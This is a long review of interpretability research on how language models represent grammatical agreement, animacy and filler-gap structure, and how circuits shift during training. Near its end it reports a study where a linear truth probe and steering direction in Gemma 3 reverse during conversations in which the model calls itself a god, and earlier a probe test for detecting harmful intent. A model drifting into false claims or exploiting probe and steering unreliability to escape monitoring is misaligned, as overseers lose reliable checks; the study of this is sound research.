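In an earlier version of their study, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors of their Pythia autoencoders contained 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small part of the variance can strongly affect the model's predictions. One autoencoder reproduced 96% of the variance in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, but replacing the stream with its reconstruction still raised the prediction loss by 0.58, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by about 44%. This autoencoder nevertheless scores 95% on the standard quality measure, because the measure compares the increase in loss with the much larger increase caused by zeroing the stream.

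The errors are also systematic, so some of them may contain structure the method cannot express. In tests on GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction did about two to four and a half times as much damage as moving it equally far in a random direction. A bigger dictionary helps only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly, and that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

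This affects the agreement circuits. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing those in the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* repeated the test on Gemma's circuit for agreement across a relative clause, and the model's performance collapsed completely.

The collapse does not necessarily mean that the errors contain grammatical number, because small losses can build up when the errors are removed at every layer. If each of 26 layers kept 95% of the signal it received, only 26% would remain at the end. Either way, a circuit that works only with its error nodes depends on a part that nobody can interpret, even if all the other nodes are labelled.

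### A practical test and the replies

If features are the units in which a model represents concepts, they should be useful for practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoder features did badly at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect. A classifier that used a single feature was much worse, and one that combined several features fitted the training data but did less well than the linear probe on new kinds of prompt.

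The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. This probe did worse on new kinds of prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. Google DeepMind then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, and other laboratories later changed their priorities too.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that such tests use autoencoders for the wrong purpose. When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, a probe can learn the best direction from the labels, while an autoencoder is trained without them. Autoencoders should be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

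Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. A person then read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit in Pythia-70M and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining the classifier's last step on the original biased data. Training directly on balanced data gave 93.0%. A method without autoencoders, which compared each biography with 20 keywords, reached 83.3%, so the features' advantage over it was modest.

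Grammatical number is a known concept with plenty of labelled examples, so a probe or DAS is usually the better tool for finding its direction. Features are more useful when the mechanism is unexpected. Marks and colleagues also grouped passages of ordinary text by what happened inside Pythia-70M, without choosing a grammatical topic, and extracted a circuit for each group. In one group, where the model was predicting "to" before an infinitive, the circuit contained two separate mechanisms. One responded to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other to an object between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to".

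## 2024 to 2026: which constructions and languages share units

Linguists use the term "agreement" for the patterns in "the keys are", "these keys" and "the girls hurt themselves", and they see the same process in English and Spanish. Marks and colleagues found that two kinds of subject-verb agreement share most of their features in a circuit, but the sentences they compared were very similar. From 2024, several groups tested whether the model parts they located follow grammatical categories across a wider range of constructions and across languages.

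### A number signal for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They used English sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, and wrote similar ones in Spanish. Activation patching revealed the same main route in both languages:

1. In English, the words of the relative clause pick up information from the subject in the middle layers.
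2. Attention head 7 in layer 13 writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the last position. It attends broadly to the earlier words, not just to the subject noun.
3. Neurons in the later MLP blocks read this signal and change the scores of the verbs. In English, the most influential is neuron 2069 in the MLP block of layer 13.

Gemma's MLP neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream *x*, and *g* is a nonlinear function:

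$$\text{activation}=g(x\cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x\cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

The second factor can be negative, so a single neuron's activation can be positive or negative. The head's output has a positive product with $w_{\text{in}}$ when the subject is plural and a negative one when it is singular. A positive activation of neuron 2069 raises the scores of "are" and "were", and a negative one raises "is" and "has". The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had a separate unit for each number. Neuron 2069 separates number imperfectly, because negative activations also promote the Spanish "continúan" and the Italian "sembrano", which are plural.

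Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction in which the head's output varied most across the English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it in sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer singular ones. The other likely next words hardly changed. This is strong evidence that English and Spanish share a signal, because the direction came from English sentences alone.

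The rest of the mechanism is only partly shared. The MLP block of layer 17 matters more in Spanish and contains neurons specific to languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the right Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects. The researchers do not claim that the signal is universal, because all three models belong to one family and English and Spanish are related languages.

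### Agreement heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared attention heads across 29 languages in six models from five families. Their prompts followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They patched each head in turn and measured how much of the preference for the right verb form patching it restored. This gave a map of important heads for each language, and within each model they correlated the maps for every pair of languages.

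The maps were similar among the 24 languages whose verbs agree with their subjects, and less similar between those languages and the four whose verb forms stayed the same. English fell in between. It was closer to the agreeing languages when changing the subject also changed the verb ("I speak", "he speaks") than when it did not ("I speak", "you speak"). The important heads also put more of their attention on the pronoun in the agreeing languages, about 29% compared with 18% in the others.

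The English result seems to show that sharing depends on the grammatical operation and not on the language, but noise could also explain it. When both subjects take the same verb form, patching has little to restore, so the map may be mostly noise, which would lower its correlation with any other map. Noise would not explain the similarity among the agreeing languages, but that similarity may partly reflect the prompts, which introduce the task as a conjugation exercise. Gidi and colleagues accept that the same heads may not handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

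### Units for 67 English phenomena

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked beyond subject-verb agreement to all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. They borrowed a method from neuroscience called functional localisation. To find the brain regions that process faces, for example, researchers compare responses to faces with responses to other objects. For each set of sentences, the team did the following in seven models:

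1. Run the model on the grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts. At the last token of each sentence, record every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer.
2. Take the absolute value of each activation. For each coordinate, compare the average for grammatical sentences, $m_G$, with the average for ungrammatical ones, $m_U$, using Welch's *t*:

$$t=\frac{m_G-m_U}{\sqrt{s_G^2/n+s_U^2/n}}$$

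3. Keep the 1% of coordinates with the highest *t*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of sentences of each kind. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.8 and both standard deviations are 1, *t* is 1.0 with 50 sentences of each kind and about 4.5 with 1,000. A high *t* therefore shows that a difference is reliable, but the difference can still be small. The Gemma model in this study has 34 layers with 2,560 coordinates each, so the top 1% contains 870 units.

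To check that the selection was stable, the team split each set in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, compared with the 1% expected by chance. When the team randomly labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%.

The units were much less stable across test collections. The units selected for subject-verb agreement using BLiMP overlapped by only about 6% to 18% with those selected using three other collections, including the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. This is well above chance, but much of the overlap between halves of BLiMP must come from features of its automatically generated sentences.

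The team next selected units using half of each set, set them to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of units. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Parameters | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 4.13 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 3.92 points |
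| Falcon 3 | 3.2 billion | 5.28 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5.54 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 billion | 20.91 points |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 billion | 0.76 points |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 12.72 points |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, the effects were inconsistent, so there is little evidence that the model depends on the selected units. The difference between selected and random units is also smaller under other settings. Zeroing 5% of the units lowered scores by 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones. Replacing activations with an average instead of zero lowered scores by 7.88 and 5.82 points, respectively. This test used one average for all units rather than each unit's own average.

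Across the 67 phenomena, the stability of a set of units, measured by the overlap between halves, had no significant relation to the damage from ablating the set.

### Coordinates of the stream are not neurons

A unit in this study is one number in the residual stream after a particular layer, whereas neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B is a hidden unit inside an MLP block. Every earlier attention head and MLP block can add to that number, so the damage from zeroing it shows that the model needs the information, but not which component computed it.

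The same coordinate also counts as a separate unit after each layer, although its value may change little between layers. One influential coordinate can therefore take up several places in the top 1%. If two phenomena share that coordinate, it is counted several times, which makes their overlap look broader than it is.

The choice of residual stream coordinates is also somewhat arbitrary. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a neuron is a distinct step in the computation. The residual stream has no such step, so one could in principle rotate it and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the model's output. The selected units and their overlaps would then be different. The number signal in Gemma 2B is a direction that may run through many coordinates, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such structure.

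They also searched the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks before these were added to the residual stream. Most of the units for agreement were in MLP outputs, while those for displaced objects and for words like "any" were mostly in attention outputs. Agreement can still depend on attention. In Gemma 2B, an attention head has to supply the subject's number before neuron 2069 can use it. All these units are coordinates of a block's output. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar *t*-test to the hidden neurons inside MLP blocks, which are closer to what "neuron" suggests.

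### Shared grammar or similar test sentences?

BLiMP groups its 67 sets into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that sets in the same category generally shared more units than sets in different categories, mainly because of the three agreement categories. These are the average overlaps across the seven models:

| Category | Within the category | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
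|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor ("themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Other categories were less coherent. Sets about quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with one another and 3.0% with sets from other categories.

The models may have general machinery for agreement, or the units may respond to something else the agreement sentences share, such as a word that does not fit its context. The method cannot easily separate these explanations because it reads the activations at the end of the sentence, after the model has processed the error. A unit that signals an error would pass the test even if it played no part in choosing a verb.

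Some results favour shared grammar. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two sets on determiners and nouns. The error comes from changing the noun in one set and the determiner in the other, so the overlap does not depend on which word is altered. The units are also not general error detectors, since no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit was in the top 1% for 52.

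The team's own control experiment suggests the opposite. They replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but caused no grammatical error, and selected units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Different kinds of agreement overlap slightly more than this, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But agreement units also overlap about twice as much with these word-swap units as with units for other grammatical phenomena.

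*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on specific errors, including agreement errors, also detected cruder damage such as deleted or shuffled words. Probes could detect grammaticality from very small groups of neurons, even groups chosen at random, though selected neurons worked better. If a signal is that widespread, finding it in a particular 1% of units is weak evidence that it is confined to them.

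Agreement might also stand out because models are good at it, though this is probably not the main reason. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports median BLiMP scores above 85% for every agreement category and below 75% for several others, including quantifiers. Poor performance could produce unreliable units and therefore low overlap, but units were stable between halves even for most of the harder phenomena.

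A better test would be to ablate only the units that different kinds of agreement share. If these units belong to a common mechanism, accuracy should fall on all kinds of agreement and change little on other phenomena. The published ablations tested each set of units only on the phenomenon used to select it.

### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma.

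| Kind of agreement | Within the category | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena | With English agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Russian, noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Russian, subject and predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Chinese, number of anaphor | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, classifier and noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
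| Chinese, gender of anaphor | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

In Russian, different kinds of agreement share units, although subject-predicate agreement hardly forms a category of its own. In Chinese, each kind of agreement is fairly consistent within itself, but different kinds share barely more than the 1% of units expected by chance, so the paper's claim that the pattern also holds there is too strong. The overlap may be low because the label "agreement" covers very different things. Chinese has classifiers, words that come between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on properties such as the noun's shape or animacy, which has little in common with matching a plural verb to a plural subject.

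The largest comparison used the subject-verb pairs in MultiBLiMP. Among 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. For 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.46 with syntactic similarity. Languages with similar syntax often also share ancestors, word endings and an alphabet, so the correlation alone does not show which of these matters.

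Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found sharing across languages using sparse autoencoders, which do not depend on the residual stream's original coordinates. For each language and concept, such as plural number, they trained a probe on the middle layer of each of two models and identified the 32 features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. In Llama-3-8B, one feature was influential in all 15 languages in the study that mark grammatical gender.

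Different concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. A single word often marks both, as the French "il" does. Overlap can thus reflect which properties occur together in text, even when linguists treat them as separate.

### Displaced objects

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty position after "liked" a gap. Many theories treat the displacement as the same process in questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy the man liked". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests seven such constructions in Pythia models using DAS, which learns a direction for swapping activations.

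They learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. If the model uses a common mechanism, swapping along this direction should turn "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him", into a sentence that can end after "liked". The directions transferred well to the held-out constructions. They transferred significantly less to subject-verb agreement and to a second control with the same possible endings but no displaced object. The second control makes it unlikely that the direction simply promotes a full stop.

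The shared mechanism does not match the usual grammatical rule exactly. Transfer was weaker when the displaced phrase changed from a person to a thing, even though the syntax was the same. It was also weak between main and embedded clauses. Boguraev and colleagues found that less common constructions tended to benefit most from directions learned on other constructions. They suggest that the model processes rare constructions with mechanisms it developed for common ones.

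DAS may exaggerate or distort such results. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that directions learned by DAS failed to generalise to sentences with new vocabulary and templates, while ordinary activation patching gave consistent results. Patching still supported the main conclusion, since the same three of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads carried information about the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. The study found no common mechanism for the contexts that allow "any", such as negation, questions and conditionals.

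Amplifying the three heads improved accuracy on several BLiMP tests with displaced phrases. It also improved subject-verb agreement, but only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause contained an attractor. The heads may therefore help the model connect words across intervening material, a function that spans several of the linguists' categories.

These findings also show that measured overlap depends on the choice of unit. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that BLiMP's filler-gap sets shared only 13.2% of their top coordinates. Although the models and sentences differed, the contrast suggests that two constructions can use the same heads without having the same top coordinates. Low overlap between coordinates is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

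### Animacy in four models

Animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, is part of meaning but also affects grammar. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the next noun is likely to name a person, while after "The bridge was flooded by the" it is likely to name a thing, such as "storm". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for this distinction in four models. It compared the average score of about 450 nouns for people with that of about as many nouns for things. For each model, it kept the smallest tested circuit whose faithfulness was at least 0.85.

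| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit's accuracy on new sentences and names | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 52% | 94% |

The Qwen circuit contains 1.74% of the model's edges, and the others contain 7% to 13%. According to Punzo and colleagues, these circuits are larger and more spread out than those for tasks such as identifying indirect objects. Most of the important components are MLP blocks, including the first one, which was also essential for agreement in GPT-2 small.

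The team searched for circuits in each model using only the sentence pairs that the model passed, so the circuits don't explain the cases it gets wrong. Each model passed fewer than half of the 9,532 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In those cases, each circuit depended heavily on a small share of its edges. Replacing the 20 highest-ranked edges with their values from the other sentence reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while no other group of 20 tested reduced it below 0.58. These edges may not be where the model computes animacy, because one of the highest-ranked runs from the input to the first MLP block, and replacing it removes much of the difference between the two verbs before the model has processed it.

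The last two columns of the table come from a test that changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using names of people and things instead of common nouns. The full models still did well, but their circuits did not. When only the answers changed, the circuits were still 69% to 89% accurate. When only the sentences changed, the GPT-2, Llama and Gemma circuits reached 70% to 95%, but Qwen's fell to 33%. A new search using the original sentences and the names found circuits that shared roughly 40% to 70% of their edges with the old ones.

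## 2024 to 2026: mechanisms that shift during training and conversation

Researchers found nearly all the mechanisms described so far in models that had finished training, and tested them mostly on short, isolated sentences. But developers often train a model further after its release, and people hold long conversations with it. A description of which parts of the model handle grammar may not stay accurate in either case.

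A model's mechanisms can shift during training because the training loss depends only on the model's predictions, and many internal arrangements give the same predictions. If two attention heads together add 4 to the score of "are", their shares may be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. Further training can move the model from one arrangement to another without changing its choice of verb. Mechanisms can also shift during a conversation because attention makes the activation at a word such as "keys" depend on every token before it. The same sentence therefore produces different activations at the start of a text and after twenty pages of conversation.

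### Agreement in eleven training runs

Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement through one training run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the minimal pairs right, and the median for the Pythia-410M runs was 96.9%. Accuracy was slightly lower at the end of training, and the average agreement gap had hardly changed.

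The mechanism kept changing after step 2,000. The researchers used relevance patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the subject contributed to agreement, and ranked the neurons. They then estimated how many of the top neurons, $C_k$, it takes for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%:

$$k_{50}=\min\big\{k:\min(\text{necessity}(C_k),\,\text{sufficiency}(C_k))\ge 50\%\big\}$$

They also measured the necessity and sufficiency of each attention head at the position before the verb. This table gives the lower of the two values for each head in Pythia-1B.

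| Step | Neurons needed ($k_{50}$) | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The set of neurons shrank to a fairly stable core. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set. The important heads, however, changed during training. Mapping the model at step 5,000 would have identified head 7 in layer 15 as the main carrier of grammatical number, but that head hardly mattered by the end of training.

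To connect the two changes, Yao and colleagues patched a neuron, then repeated the patch while preventing one head from passing the change on. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through the layer 15 head, but later many of them acted through the layer 13 head instead.

In eight of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the neuron count fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 by the end of training, though not always steadily. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and no run kept the same top three heads.

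The remaining two runs had sudden jumps in their training loss, and their circuits changed much more. In one of them, 12 neurons were enough to handle agreement at step 50,000 and 30 were enough at the end, but the two sets had no neurons in common. The jump had not damaged this model's ability to handle agreement, so a test of its behaviour would have missed the replacement. The other model lost much of that ability and had to relearn it. Its circuit went from 35 neurons to 255, with only one neuron in both sets.

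The exact counts depend on a threshold, so they matter less than the trend. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recurrent network whose smallest sufficient circuit went from four units to three between two checkpoints. The count fell because the best three-unit set crossed the 90% threshold, while accuracy was at or near 100% at both checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% makes the count rise again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues think this is because the final mechanism relies more on neurons at the position before the verb, which the count leaves out.

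### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the finished Pythia-1B. They started with neurons that scored highly in relevance patching and added a few by hand, guided by a number direction from distributed alignment search. This gave 21 candidates, of which they removed the three that mattered least. The remaining 18 neurons and one head work as follows:

1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 detect plurals. Neuron 3793 in layer 5, for example, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. In this part of the circuit, "singular" is just the absence of a plural signal.
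2. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal to the position before the verb. The head's output there has 256 dimensions, but a single direction accounts for almost all of its effect. Swapping activations along this direction has a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head and −3% for the other 255 dimensions.
3. Three neurons in layer 14 promote the correct verb. One is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have". The other two are active after singular subjects and favour singular verbs.
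4. Five more neurons in layers 14 and 15 push against the correct verb. Ablating all five widens the agreement gap by 25%. They resemble the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

The full model's average gap on these sentences is 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces it to 0.76, and patching in the activations from the other sentence of each pair turns it to −2.29. A real change of subject would turn it to −3.48. Hence

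$$\text{necessity}=\frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48}=78\%,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)}=83\%$$

For comparison, the team intervened on the same head together with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons. Necessity was 83% and sufficiency 88%, so the 18 neurons account for most of this route's effect. When the team replaced the activations of all the other neurons on the route with those from sentences with the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at 3.54.

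The researchers had found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, so they tested it on other sentences. They took 80, such as "The goal of the blockade is", from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote the counterparts with the opposite grammatical number themselves.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
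| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with 13 new subject nouns and with 36 new pairs of verb forms. This is much better generalization than the animacy circuits showed.

The circuit works much less well when an adverb comes before the verb. After "The guard near the doctors often", the full model still handles agreement well, with a gap of 3.70. Patching the circuit only reduces the gap to 0.56, so on average the model still prefers the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only right after a noun phrase. The circuit also works after "liked" in "The guard that the doctor liked", so the neurons may depend on the subject's whole phrase having just ended,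 not on the preceding word being a noun. Some other part of the model must then handle the verb after "often", and nobody has located it.

Yao and colleagues warn that the circuit is not the complete agreement mechanism. Head 2 in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information. The circuit leaves out the first MLP block, where the model may first construct the number signal, because ablating that block at the subject damages predictions too broadly. Selecting the components involved several judgement calls, so another team could reasonably have chosen different ones, and Yao and colleagues do not claim that their circuit is the smallest or best possible.

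### Does the algorithm stay the same?

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for four tasks, one of them agreement, throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For indirect objects, they found that different parts of a model could take over a job without changing how the model did it. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed stable because other heads compensated.

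Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object mechanism into three steps to check whether the algorithm had changed as well. For each step, they compared the damage from ablating the heads of the expected type with the damage from ablating every head that could affect the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed, in every model they tested. They did not run this test on agreement, where they reported only the circuit's size and which heads and MLP blocks it contained.

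Whether the agreement algorithm is stable depends on how finely it is described. At the coarsest level it could not have changed, because any mechanism has to register the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position and favour a verb form. At a finer level, the results of Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia-1B added a stage. The largest relevance score of any neuron at the position before the verb rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 by the end of training. The early route ran through attention heads in the last layer, where later neurons had little opportunity to act on their output. The route then moved to layer 13, which allowed the readout neurons to act on it. *CausalGym* had found a similar change in Pythia-1B for two other constructions, where a direct route formed first and intermediate steps appeared later.

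The final circuit also may not explain the model's behaviour earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a head that attends strongly to the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia-160M. At step 2,000, when the model does worse than chance on indirect objects, this head puts only 0.9% of its attention on the second mention of that name, so something else must have caused the model's early mistakes. By step 3,000, the head puts 85% of its attention there.

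Some of the turnover may come from how researchers label heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. Some early induction heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text, and ablation showed that the circuit no longer depended on them. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token and no longer passed the test for induction heads, but ablating them still damaged the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), by contrast, reports a model whose five induction heads kept their role when its training switched from one collection of web text to another.

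### Semantic roles and Python keywords

Meaning-related circuits develop in a similarly uneven way. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied semantic roles, such as the place or the instrument of an action. Their minimal pairs differ only in the words that signal the role. The model should predict a place such as "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument such as "truck" after "The courier delivered the package with the". They used EAP-IG to extract the 200 strongest edges at each checkpoint of Pythia-1B.

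For three of the four roles described in detail, the most important heads and MLP blocks were fairly stable by step 5,000, but the strengths of the connections kept changing until the end of training. The circuits' faithfulness also rose and fell. For the role of the person who benefits from an action, it jumped around step 50,000, dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A circuit can therefore keep the same components while the share of the model's behavior it accounts for changes.

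Aljaafari and colleagues also report that some circuits became necessary within the first 512 steps. This is doubtful, because Yao and colleagues found that no Pythia model in their study got even 2% of agreement pairs right by step 512, and Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from such early checkpoints generally meaningless. The claim that 20 components hold about 90% of a circuit's importance is also weaker than it sounds, because each final circuit has only 200 edges and 31 to 36 components.

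The least stable neurons found so far are in a model trained on code. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", through two trillion tokens of training. For each element, the study selected the 7,373 MLP neurons (5%) that responded most strongly to it. Sixteen of the elements have positions where the grammar dictates the next token. Prediction at these positions stopped improving after 4% of training, but the set of neurons selected for each of the 169 elements was still changing when training ended.

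Removing the current neurons at the end of training raised the loss at those positions by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the neurons selected at the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 more, which is not clearly different from chance. However, 57% of the neurons that left a set returned later, compared with 17% of similar neurons. Wilam concludes that a lasting pool of neurons can perform the function, and that the subset in use keeps changing.

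This seems to contradict the stable core in Pythia-1B, perhaps because the two studies selected neurons differently. Yao and colleagues chose a few dozen for their effect on the output, and Wilam chose thousands for the strength of their response. Many neurons that respond to a word may contribute little to the output, so training can probably change them more freely. The code study also supports the use of probes, since a linear probe identified the Python elements with at least 99.8% accuracy at each of the three checkpoints tested, even though the neurons had changed in between.

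### Factual answers that change sides during a conversation

In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a probe can become misleading within a single conversation, without any change to the model's parameters. They mainly studied Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, using yes/no questions they had written, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with both answers and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was true. Supplying the answers let them study false answers that the model would never have produced on its own.

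If φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers to a question *q*, the result for a set of questions is the margin

$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\big[\varphi(q,a^+)-\varphi(q,a^-)\big]$$

Suppose the probe scores the true answer to a question 3 and the false one −2, a margin of 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the probe ranks the false answer as more factual.

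In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. After this exchange, the margin for general science questions was negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that its direction had to separate true from false answers in both cases.

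They tested this second probe on two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had written Gemma's side of both conversations, which the researchers presented to Gemma as its own. In both, the margin for general facts stayed positive, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

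The model's answers changed in much the same way. This table shows how many it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's direction was fixed, so the answers moved along it. The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, so its meaning had not simply reversed. It may track what is true according to the character the model is playing, which is the kind of explanation Lampinen and colleagues favour. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less after science fiction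 stories that the user had requested. It partly recovered when the model criticised its own earlier answers at the end of the chakras conversation.

The effect of steering (adding a direction to the activations to influence the output) also depended on the conversation. For this test, the researchers found a direction, at the token before the answer, that pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction pushed it towards "No" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed towards "Yes", so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

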